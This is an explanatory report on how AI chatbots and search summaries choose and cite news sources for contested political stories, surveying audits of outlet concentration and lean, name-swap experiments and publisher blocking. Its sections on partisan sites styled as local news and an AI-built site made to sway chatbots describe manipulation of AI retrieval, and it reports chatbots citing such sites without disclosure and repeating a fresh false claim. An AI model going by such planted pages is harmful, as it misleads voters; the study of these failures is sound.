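# How an AI summarizing contested news should choose sources for each side

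## How an AI news summary is made and where sources are chosen

An AI news summary is a short text that a language model writes from articles on the websites of newspapers, broadcasters and other publishers. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write these summaries on request, and search engines now show similar summaries above their links. These systems mainly use two techniques. In retrieval, the system searches for documents and passes some of them to the language model. In multi-document summarization, the model merges several articles about the same event into one text.

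Summarizing one article is simpler than merging several. A reader who opens an article and asks for a shorter version has already chosen the source, and AI tools handle this task fairly well. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (2026) tested AI-equipped web browsers on political articles from 15 outlets, five each on the left, in the center and on the right, and found their summaries broadly accurate. When a reader asks a question instead, the system chooses which articles to merge. On a contested story, that choice determines which positions the reader sees and who represents each one.

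The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that about 10% of people use AI chatbots for news in a given week, up from 7% a year earlier. The survey covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford, where the institute is based. Only 1% call AI their main source of news. Among those who use chatbots for news, 35% say they do so to compile stories from different outlets, which is the task this report covers. Many more people see AI text without asking for it. Simon's *AI is becoming an information gateway* (2026) reports that 57% of people in a separate nine-country survey had seen AI-generated answers in a search engine in the past week, though not necessarily about news.

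### From question to summary

Suppose a reader asks a chatbot about a bill that would raise a state's minimum wage to $20 an hour. The system first decides whether to search the web. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for software developers, Claude searches when a request depends on recent or changing information and answers from memory when it draws on stable knowledge. A new bill should trigger a search, because an answer from memory would leave out all current coverage. Systems have not always searched when they should. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 14,000 answers from spring 2025, on all kinds of topics, and found no recorded web search behind 15.6% of them, although every model had search switched on.

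If the system searches, it rarely uses the reader's own words. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries, and may send narrower queries after looking at the first results. The reader's approximate location and facts that ChatGPT has saved from earlier conversations can also change these queries. Google's *AI features and your website* describes a similar technique in Google's AI search features, called "query fan-out", which issues several related searches across subtopics. For the wage bill, a model might search for the date of the vote and for research on wages and poverty. A good article about restaurants that expect to close may match neither query, in which case the system won't find it.

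*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) measured how rewriting a question affects search by comparing, on 809 questions, searches that used the original question with searches that used model-written queries. The original question found a larger share of the correct documents in every comparison, by 7 to 13 percentage points depending on which of six models wrote the queries. Political disputes have no known set of correct documents, so nobody can say how large the loss is there, but rewriting causes it in the same way.

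The best count of the searches and citations behind an AI answer comes from shopping questions rather than news. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, repeatedly sent 651 questions about home internet service to a small model behind ChatGPT. They used the developer interface, which returns the searches and their results along with the answer. The model wrote about four queries per question. It kept 43% of the question's words and added a brand that the user had not named to 28% of its queries. Between two runs on the same day, the queries overlapped by only 2.7% and the cited pages by 15%. If the pattern is at all similar for news, two readers who ask about the wage bill on the same afternoon may get summaries based on largely different articles.

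A search can return only pages the search provider can access, and publishers partly control that access. OpenAI asks websites that want to appear in ChatGPT's results to admit its crawler, the program that collects pages. Google lets publishers limit how much of a page its search features may show. Companies that build their own products on Claude can restrict searches to a list of approved websites or block particular ones. An outlet can therefore be missing from a summary because of its own policy on AI companies or a developer's settings, regardless of the quality of its reporting. Whatever the reason, even a major outlet can be missing. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes an Icelandic test in which none of 287 answers cited the country's most widely used news source.

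The system then cuts the results down. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) treats this as a separate step, in which the search product reorders or shortens its list of candidates and puts some of the material into the model's context, the text the model can take into account as it writes. In the basic version of Anthropic's tool, every search result goes into the context. In newer versions, Claude first writes and runs a small program that filters the results and keeps what looks relevant. So a search can find an article that the model never reads. Developers can also cap the number of searches. Anthropic says that a question about a single fact typically takes one to three searches, while a comparison can take ten or more. A tight cap will therefore harm answers about disputes most, since they require comparison.

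Most of the remaining pages go uncited. In tests by Chen and Koudas, ChatGPT's searches returned an average of 26 pages per question, and the answer cited three. The model cited 43.8% of the pages at the top of its own ranking and 3.5% of those in places 11 to 20. The order in which the model sees the pages explains part of this difference. When the researchers showed ChatGPT's model the same eight sources in different orders, it cited a given source in 60% of answers if that source came first and 43% if it came last. Gemini's model showed no such preference.

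The last stage is writing the summary, which involves merging the retrieved documents. One experimental system in *Beyond Relevance* (2026) generates ten queries, takes the top five documents for each, extracts the key facts from every document and has a language model group them. This turns up to 50 documents into a grouped list of facts. If the extraction step does not pick out an argument as a key fact, the system drops it, even though it retrieved the article containing that argument.

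An AI summary can cite an article that had little influence on its text. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) measures how often an answer cites a page separately from how much the page appears to influence the answer's wording and structure. A summary of the wage dispute could link to an opponent's article and still take every sentence from the bill's supporters. A page can also influence an answer that doesn't cite it.

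Outsiders can see only some of this process. Using the developer interface, Chen and Koudas could trace every page that ChatGPT cited back to one of its searches. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (2026) reports that in ChatGPT's ordinary interface, most of the credited sources do not appear in the displayed search results. A reader of the finished summary cannot tell which articles the system passed over.

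### Outlet, article, speaker and position

Discussions of whether a summary's sources are balanced often confuse four things: the outlet, the article, the speaker and the position. The outlet is the publisher, and the article is one item it published. The speaker is a person quoted in the article or a guest who wrote it. The position is the speaker's answer to the disputed question, for instance that the state should reject the wage bill.

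The best statement of one side's case may appear in an outlet that leans the other way. For example, a left-leaning newspaper might print a guest column by the Republican state senator who leads the opposition to the bill. The senator works through the payrolls of three restaurants, cites the legislature's own budget office on likely job losses, and replies to the supporters' main argument. On the same day, a right-leaning website runs six paragraphs on the bill, quotes a party spokesman who calls it a disaster, and moves on to the governor's chances of reelection. A system that takes one article from an outlet on each side will get its case against the bill from the website, even though the newspaper column makes that case much better.

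The mismatch occurs in ordinary news reports as well as guest columns. A single article may quote a union organizer, an economist and a restaurant owner who disagree with one another, and a label on the outlet can't show whose views ended up in the summary.

Some evaluators already label a cited item separately from its outlet. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI answers about the news, sorts each cited source into one of six types: primary, scholarly, think tank, journalistic, commercial or informal. It separately records whether the outlet is under state control. Neither label identifies the speaker or the position, which readers most need to know to judge whether each side got a fair hearing.

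### Slant without error

A summary can favor one side even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose the budget office estimates that the wage bill would raise pay for 400,000 workers and eliminate 15,000 jobs.

Selection is the choice of which articles and speakers to include. Even if a summary quotes everyone correctly, quoting two labor economists for the bill and one angry café owner against it leaves the impression that only one side has expertise. Omission is leaving out material the system already has, such as when a summary gives a report's figure for higher pay but not its figure for lost jobs. Framing steers the reader through wording, facts and emphasis. "The bill would lift pay for 400,000 workers" and "the bill would force employers to raise wages" can describe the same provision, but the first emphasizes who gains and the second who has to pay.

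Some of these slants are easier to catch than others. A reader can find a missing figure or a loaded verb by comparing the summary with the articles it cites. That comparison won't reveal a slant from source selection, because the article that would have made the difference isn't cited. This slant also has the most chances to arise, since nearly all the points where an article can be dropped come before the model starts writing.

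### Accuracy, neutrality, balance and due weight

A summary is accurate if its statements match the facts. Accuracy is the easiest quality to test, and chatbots do well on it. Over two weeks in February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots 2,100 questions drawn from same-day BBC reporting in six languages. The best system, Gemini 3 Flash, picked the right answer from five options 95.6% of the time. When the chatbots had to answer without options, their scores fell by an average of 16 to 17 percentage points. Developers have since released stronger models.

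Over 70% of the errors arose in retrieval. *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary of the same research from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), reports that in 38.8% of the wrong answers the chatbot had failed to find relevant material, and in 32.7% it had answered from an article on the same theme that contained different facts. One question in Hindi asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The question was about a BBC Hindi article that put the share at 7%. The chatbot instead found an English-language industry site that put it at 10 to 12%, read that figure correctly, and answered 10%.

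Each of these questions had a single right answer, such as a date or a place. The question of whether a state should raise its minimum wage has no such answer, so a high score on this test doesn't show how well a chatbot would summarize that dispute. Judging the summary takes three further standards. Neutrality means describing the dispute without taking a side in the summary's own voice. Balance is how the sides compare in the space they get and in the quality of the sources and speakers who represent them. Due weight means giving each position space in proportion to its support in reliable sources or evidence.

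Balance and due weight lead to the same summary when the evidence is fairly even, but to different ones when it isn't. If nearly all the evidence supports one answer, a summary that gives each side equal space is balanced, and it may be neutral in tone and accurate in every sentence, but it gives the weaker position more weight than the evidence supports. This is usually called false balance, and experiments have tested how it affects readers' beliefs.

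## Which articles AI systems find and cite

To study how AI systems choose articles, researchers mostly audit the finished products. They send a system many questions, collect the links in its answers and classify the outlets behind them. These audits count citations, so they miss any page that influenced an answer without being linked. They are still the main evidence on what deployed systems do, because AI companies disclose little about how their products choose among news outlets.

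### Concentration and lean in real users' searches

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analyzes 24,069 conversations from AI Search Arena, a platform where visitors type a question, see answers from two AI search systems and may vote for the better one. The conversations took place between March and May 2025 and involved 12 models from OpenAI, Google and the AI search company Perplexity. The answers contained 366,087 citations, of which 9% pointed to news outlets. Most of the questions were about subjects such as technology, sports and entertainment, so the results describe AI search in general better than they describe AI search on political news.

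To measure how concentrated the news citations were, Yang used the Gini index, which economists usually apply to incomes. It averages the difference in citations between every two outlets and divides that average by twice the mean number of citations per outlet:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here n is the number of outlets, xᵢ is the number of citations to outlet i, and x̄ is the mean. If four outlets get ten citations each, G is 0. If one outlet gets 37 and the other three get one each, G is about 0.68. A value near 1 means almost all citations go to very few outlets.

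| Provider | Gini index | Share of news citations going to its top 20 outlets | Share going to left-leaning outlets | Share going to right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.83 | 67.3% | 14.5% | 0.3% |
| Perplexity | 0.77 | 28.5% | 23.6% | 1.2% |
| Google | 0.69 | 31.9% | 26.3% | 0.8% |

Two news agencies, Reuters and the Associated Press (AP), received 35% of the news citations from OpenAI's models. The Gini index is only a rough measure of this concentration. Perplexity scores higher than Google, even though Perplexity's top 20 outlets have a smaller share of its citations, because it cited 1,430 outlets, many of them only once or twice. The index also leaves out any outlet that a system never cites. A high value doesn't necessarily mean that readers see few positions, since one Reuters report on a minimum-wage bill may quote both supporters and opponents.

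The lean scores come from a dataset of more than 1.5 million Twitter users matched to voter registration records. The scale runs from −1, for outlets shared mostly by Democrats, to +1, for outlets shared mostly by Republicans. Yang treated scores between −0.33 and 0.33 as center. Roughly three-quarters or more of each provider's news citations went to center outlets, and most of the rest went to left-leaning ones. Perplexity cited left-leaning outlets about 20 times as often as right-leaning ones, and the gap was wider for Google and OpenAI. In a regression on English-language answers that controlled for question type, topic and the user's country, the baseline was 18.5% left-leaning and 2.5% right-leaning.

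Some of the political labels behind these numbers look odd. *The New York Times*, CNN and *The Guardian* count as center. The left-leaning group includes Spain's *El País*, France's *Le Monde*, the Russian business site RBC and Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of internet jokes. Those four supply nearly a third of the left-leaning citations from OpenAI's models. A score based on which Americans share a link is weak evidence of where a Spanish newspaper stands in Spanish politics, so the true left-leaning share could be higher or lower than reported. Labeling problems are much less likely to explain the near absence of right-leaning outlets.

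Yang found no significant link between users' preferences and the lean or quality of the cited outlets in 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news and the user picked a winner. Users tended to prefer longer answers. A sample of that size could miss a small effect, but a company that tunes its product to user votes will probably have little reason to change its mix of outlets.

### Differences between models

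In *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) studied more political material, with 24 topics that included the Gaza war, U.S. tariffs and sea-level rise. Every evening for a week in May 2025, they asked GPT-4o-Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash for the ten latest articles on each topic and ran matching searches on Google News. Google News returned an average of 19.8 different outlets per topic, compared with 15.2 for Gemini, 13.1 for Claude and 11.1 for GPT-4o-Mini, although the difference between Gemini and Google News was not statistically significant. Only GPT-4o-Mini's articles were spread significantly less evenly across outlets than those from Google News, which fits Yang's finding that OpenAI's models were the most concentrated.

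GPT-4o-Mini and Claude returned outlets further to the right than Google News did, while Gemini returned outlets slightly further to the left. These comparisons use ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, which places outlets on a seven-step scale from extreme left to extreme right. All three models showed *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* less prominently than Google News did.

When the researchers added a description of the reader to the prompt (left or right, rich or poor, young or old, male or female), none of their main results changed significantly. They also sent repeated requests to GPT-4o-Mini on ten topics, and the lists of links it returned had a median similarity of 0.8, where 1 means identical. These lists varied much less than the shopping answers that Chen and Koudas collected, where most of the cited pages changed between two runs. A fixed request for the latest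 articles on a named topic probably leaves a model less room to vary its searches than an open question does.

Changing the model makes a larger difference. In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five models the same simple question about each of the 35 Senate races on each of the 18 days before the November 2026 U.S. midterm elections, collecting 15,750 answers. For the same question on the same day, most pairs of models shared fewer than 10% of their sources. The news outlet used most also differed by model: AP for GPT, Yahoo for Claude, PBS for Gemini and *The New York Times* for Grok.

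The systems cited different sources partly because they searched for different things. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%, while GPT and Gemini rarely looked for polls and searched mainly for the candidates' positions. About a quarter of GPT's citations went to government websites and almost a fifth to the candidates' own campaign sites, while more than half of Claude's went to news. A voter using GPT would therefore often get each candidate's position from the candidate, while one using Claude would more often get a journalist's account of the race, and perhaps less about what either candidate proposed.

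### Why audits disagree about political lean

Yang found a strong tilt to the left, while Minici and colleagues found that two of three models leaned right relative to their comparison. Both findings can be correct, even though the audits took place in the same months.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Suppose a chatbot's answers about the wage bill contain 100 news citations: 20 to left-leaning outlets, 75 to center outlets and 5 to right-leaning ones. Compared with an even split between left and right, the chatbot leans left. If Google News returns 30 left-leaning and 5 right-leaning articles for the same searches, the chatbot leans right of Google News. If left-leaning outlets published four times as many articles about the bill as right-leaning ones, the chatbot's citations match the coverage. If voters divide evenly on the bill, the chatbot cites right-leaning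 outlets too rarely to match the electorate.

Minici and colleagues used Google News as their baseline, and earlier audits that both papers cite had found that Google's news results favor left-leaning outlets. A model can therefore cite a more right-leaning mix of outlets than Google News does and still cite far more outlets on the left than on the right. Yang describes a similar result from Jaidka and Furniturewala, who sent more than 80,000 queries about 11 countries with elections to a GPT-4o search tool and to Google News. The AI tool leaned left, but slightly less than Google News did. Any baseline an auditor picks amounts to a view about whose balance a summary should reflect.

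A system's measured political lean also depends on how outlets are scored. *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* are in the center of Yang's three groups, so a system that cites them less looks no different politically. Media Bias/Fact Check's scale has a separate category for outlets just left of center, and if the two papers fall there, a model that shows them less often will score further to the right.

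Models change quickly, so an audit from 2025 may not describe the products people use now. In May 2025, according to Minici and colleagues, Claude stood out for citing official and advocacy sites such as the White House, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the American Civil Liberties Union, while GPT-4o-Mini kept most closely to news. By the 2026 midterms, GPT cited many government pages and Claude almost none. Some of this reversal may come from the prompts, since one team asked for news articles and the other asked about an election.

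Political groups also test chatbots. The Media Research Center, a conservative organization that monitors the press, accuses them of passing on left-wing media bias. In one test, it asked for the latest major developments involving Graham Platner, a Democratic Senate candidate whose deleted Reddit posts included one that appeared to mock a wounded soldier. Three major chatbots largely ignored the posts, and Gemini mentioned that Platner had been on the cover of *Time*. A test like this can show that particular answers left out a story many voters would want to know about, but showing a general lean would require asking the same question about Republican candidates with comparable controversies, running each question several times, and deciding beforehand what counts as a major development.

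Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports on a broader test by the company Forum AI, which put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. In that test, 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or source selection. That figure combines three faults, so it doesn't show how many answers were slanted. According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), Forum AI also found that the answers with the strongest-looking citations were among the most likely to contain buried factual errors.

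### Blocks, licenses and paywalls

Some articles are never available for a system to choose. The clearest case is the BBC, Britain's most widely used and trusted news outlet. *Revealed* (2026), from the British think tank the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), gives results from 100 news queries put to four AI tools. The BBC never appeared in answers from ChatGPT or Gemini. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, used it in 52.5% of answers, and Perplexity used it in 36%.

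The BBC blocks AI crawlers through robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a website automated programs should not visit. Compliance is voluntary, and the four tools treated the BBC differently. OpenAI said, in a reply printed in City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*, that it respects the choice of publishers like the BBC to stay out. *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) describes the other tools as of January 2026. Publishers could opt out of Gemini without affecting their place in Google Search, but they could not do the same with AI Overviews. Perplexity cited the BBC more than any other news outlet despite the block. The internet company Cloudflare had accused Perplexity of evading such blocks with undeclared crawlers. Perplexity answered that it respects robots.txt and had changed its agreements with outside firms that crawl for it.

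With the BBC absent, *The Guardian* appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers, compared with 4% for *The Telegraph*, 3% for GB News, 1% for *The Sun* and 0% for the *Daily Mail*. *The Guardian* is on the left and the other four are on the right, so British users of ChatGPT would rarely have seen right-wing outlets. Tobitt reports that, across the four tools, an average of 34% of news citations went to a single brand.

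IPPR calls its test small. Claude wrote the queries, which covered celebrities and sport as well as politics, and Google produced an AI Overview for only 61 of them. IPPR also campaigns for AI companies to pay for news. This casts little doubt on the finding that the BBC was missing, but the percentages for individual newspapers could be quite different for political questions alone.

OpenAI may favor outlets it has licensing deals with, such as *The Guardian*. A deal can't fully explain why AI systems cite *The Guardian*, though, because Google's Gemini cited it in 53% of its answers. Minici and colleagues provide better evidence. They listed 68 outlets with publicly documented OpenAI partnerships and found that GPT-4o-Mini ranked these outlets higher, and gave them a larger share of its results, than the other systems did. Because they compared the same outlets across systems, the partners'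 general prominence can't explain the difference. The comparison doesn't show whether OpenAI's system favors partners or has access to articles that its competitors can't open.

Some kinds of publisher are probably more likely than others to block AI companies. A newspaper that sells its reporting has a reason to keep them out until they pay, while a campaign, lobby group or government that wants to spread a message has good reason to let them in. In the wage dispute, the restaurant association and the union would both leave their websites open, but the newspaper that checked both sides' figures might block access. The summary could then balance the two interested parties but cite no one who had checked their claims.

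Paywalls appear to have only a small effect on whether AI systems can convey an outlet's reporting, at least for ordinary news. In *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) asked four models about 140 articles that seven Canadian outlets had published in February 2026. A language model judged whether each answer conveyed some of the article's distinctive reporting. The answers did so in 64% of cases for paywalled outlets and 70% for free ones. In most cases the model had found the same story elsewhere, because other outlets had covered the event, a news agency had distributed the report or an aggregator had reposted it. Sometimes the models cited paywalled pages directly and reproduced long passages, which suggests that some paywalls stop human readers but not automated retrieval.

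Bridgman and Owen note that paywalls still work for journalism distinctive enough to have no free equivalent. That could weaken a summary of a dispute. Many outlets will report that the state senate voted on the wage bill, but only one has the economist's column that makes the best case against it. If a paywall blocks that column, the summary will have the facts of the vote but a weaker version of the argument.

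### Partisan sites styled as local news

Sites that hide their politics are a different problem because they enter the pool easily. Some political groups run websites that look like local newspapers and publish material favorable to their own candidates. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested how often chatbots cite these partisan sites, and its analysts published the results in *Politico* on September 25, 2026. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of 168 answers from seven chatbots cited at least one such site. Only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. Another 7.7% figure covers the answers whose text named no source except a partisan site.

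The rates ranged from 70.8% for ChatGPT to 29.2% for Grok. The ranking is unreliable because the seven chatbots gave only 168 answers in total, presumably about 24 each. The prompts also involved 12 partisan sites that NewsGuard had selected, six on each side, so the share for everyday election questions may be much lower than 48.2%. The missing disclosure is a more reliable finding, because it held in all but one of about 80 answers that cited a partisan site.

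Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published far more often in the period. A system with no political preference would still cite left-leaning sites more often if they supplied more of the available pages. A party or its allies can change that supply by publishing more.

NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these findings. It sells a browser extension for $4.95 a month that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, and the Pew Research Center reports that NewsGuard is launching a news chatbot that will use only outlets it has rated as reliable. Confirmation from others is therefore useful, and two news organizations have provided some.

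Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reports that ChatGPT cited a network of these websites when the public broadcaster NPR asked it about competitive House races, while Google's products avoided promoting them. The sites appeared in 19 responses, about half of the total, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026). When NPR asked which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district care about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, credited him with the most detailed published plan and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon. Huo reports that the Beacon had published 16 stories, all about McCann. It is one of ten sites that each promote a single House Democrat, within a larger group of 37. NPR could not find out who runs them, and the House Democrats' campaign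 committee denied involvement.

The Michigan example also suggests why the method works. Few outlets write about one candidate's affordability plan in one district, and a page devoted to it will match the query better than a general report on the race. The chatbot then treats the existence of a detailed page as evidence that the candidate has a plan. A Republican whose plan appears only in a speech that nobody has written up online will seem to have no plan.

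The other confirmation concerns a right-wing site. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) discusses tests in which *The Washington Post* asked chatbots about the midterms. ChatGPT cited a site called the Ballot Brief in 22% of its answers, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. One man built the site with AI to influence what chatbots tell voters. Claude at first relied on established voter guides from nonprofits, but in the *Post*'s second round of tests it frequently linked to the Ballot Brief too. A system that passes a check early in a campaign may therefore fail it a few weeks later, once someone has written pages for chatbots to cite.

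An outlet's name would not have helped readers in any of these cases. Novaknown recounts that in Alaska, a group called American Independent Media was behind The Alaska Independent, and the Republican-aligned group One Nation was behind The Alaska Navigator. The Juneau Independent, which reported this, is an ordinary local outlet with no connection to either. To treat the three differently, a system needs ownership information from outside their own pages.

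### State media and foreign propaganda

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots failed less often than search engines in a test NPR ran with NewsGuard, even though the test was more lenient on search engines. A chatbot failed if, for example, it repeated a false narrative as true or accepted a false premise in the question. A search engine failed only if all the relevant links on its first page offered only false information.

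An AI system can reject a false claim and still cite the outlets that spread it. In the same test, AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at about the same rates as ordinary search results did. Forum AI found that about 15% of the chatbot responses in its study cited at least one state-controlled foreign outlet. Such a citation may be legitimate. A Russian state news agency is a good source for Moscow's position on a ceasefire but a poor one for whether the other side broke the ceasefire, and a count of citations doesn't distinguish between the two uses.

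New false claims may be harder for AI systems to handle than familiar ones, because in the first days the only pages on the subject may be the ones spreading the claim. Once a claim has circulated for months, a search can usually find articles that refute it. On October 20, 2026, a day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused the Democratic Senate nominee James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods.

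## How an outlet's name changes what a model selects

An audit of a finished chatbot can show that it cites left-leaning outlets more often than right-leaning ones, but not why. The search may have returned more articles from left-leaning outlets, the model may have found their text more useful, or the publishers' names may have influenced its choice. Researchers can separate the last two causes by giving a model a fixed set of articles and changing only the names attached to them.

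### Two articles on the same event

Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, collected 1,340 pairs of news articles from 2024. Each pair covers one event, with one article from the left and one from the right according to AllSides, a website that rates the political lean of news outlets. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote a neutral question that both articles could answer. The model under test received the question and both passages, each about 90 words long and followed by its outlet's name, and had to write an answer citing exactly one of them. The researchers ran every pair in both orders because models often favor a passage for its position.

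In one pair, CNN Business and Fox Business report the same U.S. jobs figures. Either article answers the question, so a model that didn't care about outlets should cite each about half the time. In the sample answers, GPT-4o cited CNN when it saw the names and Fox when it didn't. One example could be chance, so the researchers added up the choices across all pairs in a Citation Preference Index (CPI):

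CPI = (left − right) / (left + right) × 100%

Here "left" and "right" are the numbers of citations to each side's articles. If a model cites the left article in 110 answers and the right article in 90, its CPI is 20/200, or 10%. A model that cites both sides equally often scores 0.

The researchers also ran the test with the names removed and with the two names in each pair swapped. In the swapped version, an article still counts as left or right according to its real publisher.

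| Model | CPI with real names | CPI with names removed | CPI with names swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.8% | 2.1% | −0.7% |
| GPT-4o | 9.2% | 5.1% | 2.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.7% | 1.4% | −4.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.0% | 1.2% | −2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.6% | 4.1% | −3.3% |

A model that selected articles only by their text would have the same score in all three columns, while one that selected only by outlet name would score 0 in the second column and the opposite of its first score in the third. Four of the models are closer to the second pattern, since removing the names cut their scores by 61 to 79%. GPT-4o fits the paper's title less well, because more than half of its tilt remained without names, and it still cited the left's articles more often when they carried the right's names.

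These effects are small next to the skew in deployed systems. A CPI of 10% means the left gets 55 citations out of 100. The same formula gives more than 90% for all three providers when applied to the left and right shares in Yang's audit of AI search. Yang scored outlets differently, and a small preference could add up over many choices, but most of that skew probably has causes other than the model's reaction to names. The supply of articles may be one cause. The search step may be another, although the six standard retrieval methods that Dai and colleagues tested showed little tilt in either direction.

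The wording of the question also affected the selection more than the names did. When GPT-4o was tested on questions it had written itself, its CPI rose to 24.4% if the question was based on the left article alone and fell to −6.7% if it was based on the right article alone. A reader who asks how many jobs the minimum-wage bill will destroy may therefore change the selection more than any publisher's name does.

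Models could identify an outlet's lean far better from its name than from an article's text. GPT-4o labeled 63.6% of articles correctly from the text, where guessing would get 50%, and 99.8% from the name alone. Part of this gap exists because the labels are based on ratings of outlets. A model that has learned those ratings will label articles almost perfectly from the name, while the text of a plain report on jobs figures may contain no lean to detect.

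### An AI editor with three articles

In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) took 3,855 events from AllSides, each with one article from the left, one from the center and one from the right. Twelve models played a news editor who picks the article that best meets journalistic standards. The study tested six conditions: outlet names hidden, names shown, names shown with an instruction not to be biased, and three in which names were swapped, one for each pair of political leans.

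Most models chose left and center outlets more often when they could see the names. Swapping the names also changed the choices, with articles from the right chosen more often under a left or center outlet's name. The names added to a skew against articles from the right that existed even without them.

In a separate experiment, the researchers wrote pairs of news stories with the same content and attached different outlets to them. If names made no difference, a model would choose each outlet in about half of its comparisons. The outlets' selection rates had a standard deviation of 21 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and 8 for the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. Llama models showed a similar difference between sizes. Larger models have probably learned more about outlets' reputations, but later training also matters. A version of Llama-3.1-8B with different later training had a standard deviation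 of only 4 points, compared with 19 for the usual version.

Khan and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two outlets had higher standards. The answers often differed from the models' choices between articles. The standard deviation was 29 points for Mistral-Nemo's stated preferences but 10 for its choices. A developer therefore can't find out how a model will select articles by asking which outlets it trusts.

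A name can also change how a model classifies an article it has already received. Park and Kim (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models*, had models label articles as left, center or right, first without an outlet and then with each of nine outlets attached. The labels moved toward the outlet's lean. Invented names such as Patriot's Chronicle and Progressive Voice also affected most models, so a publisher can influence them by choosing a suggestive name. But an outlet's name is real evidence of an article's lean, because a reader guessing the lean would use it too.

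### Reputation or politics

It may be reasonable for a model to prefer certain outlets. An outlet that checks facts and corrects its errors deserves more trust than one that doesn't, and human editors take this into account. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, the outlets on the left included the Associated Press (AP) and *The New York Times*, while those on the right included Breitbart, The Epoch Times and *National Review*. A model that chose among these outlets by reputation alone could easily favor the left.

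Neither of the two main studies can rule out that models chose outlets by reputation rather than politics. Khan and colleagues asked for the article with the best journalistic standards, so a model that relied on reputation was arguably following instructions. Their models favored center outlets as well as left ones, which fits a preference for reputation at least as well as a political preference. Dai and colleagues asked for the most relevant article, which gave models less reason to rely on reputation, but they left out center outlets and did not match left and right outlets for reliability. A better test would compare outlets that have similar records for accuracy but different politics. It would also pair careless left-wing sites with careful right-wing newspapers, because a preference for reputation and a preference for the left would then lead to opposite choices.

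Models respond to a source's credibility when politics plays no part. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models conflicting facts about fictional people, places and organizations, attributed to invented sources with no political history. The models generally favored government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. They also favored newspapers with larger circulations. This shows that these models prefer reputable publishers, but not how much of the tilt toward real left-leaning outlets that preference explains.

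Schuster and colleagues made up newspapers by adding fictional places to common titles such as "Herald". Based on the name alone, models gave more weight to a claim from one of these newspapers than to a claim from a named person. This suggests why political groups build websites that look like local newspapers. The Kalamazoo Beacon, which published only stories about one Democratic candidate, has this kind of name. Models could also switch to the less credible source's claim when it appeared more than once, so a network of sites that carry the same claim could benefit from both effects.

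A model's preference for an outlet can become unfair to individual articles even if it starts from real differences in quality. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, trained three small models to choose the better of two products, using made-up shop names. One shop had the better product in 80% of the training examples. When the researchers offered equally good products, the models picked that shop 70 to 75% of the time. If models learn about news in the same way, they will favor an outlet that is usually better even when its article on the wage bill is no better than its competitor's.

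When an AI summarizes a dispute, how much an outlet's reputation should matter depends on what the AI needs from the article. If two articles give different figures for the jobs a wage bill would eliminate, an outlet's better record for accuracy is a good reason to believe its figure. Reputation matters much less when the AI needs the best argument against the bill, because a state senator's reasoning is equally strong wherever it appears. A model that prefers reputable outlets for both tasks will make better choices between figures but may pass over the strongest argument.

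### Evidence from newer models

These news experiments used models that are now old. Dai and colleagues tested GPT-4o and open models from 2024, and the newest models in the other two studies are from the GPT-4.1 family, released in April 2025. Nobody seems to have published the same kind of name-swap experiment on political news with the strongest models of late 2026.

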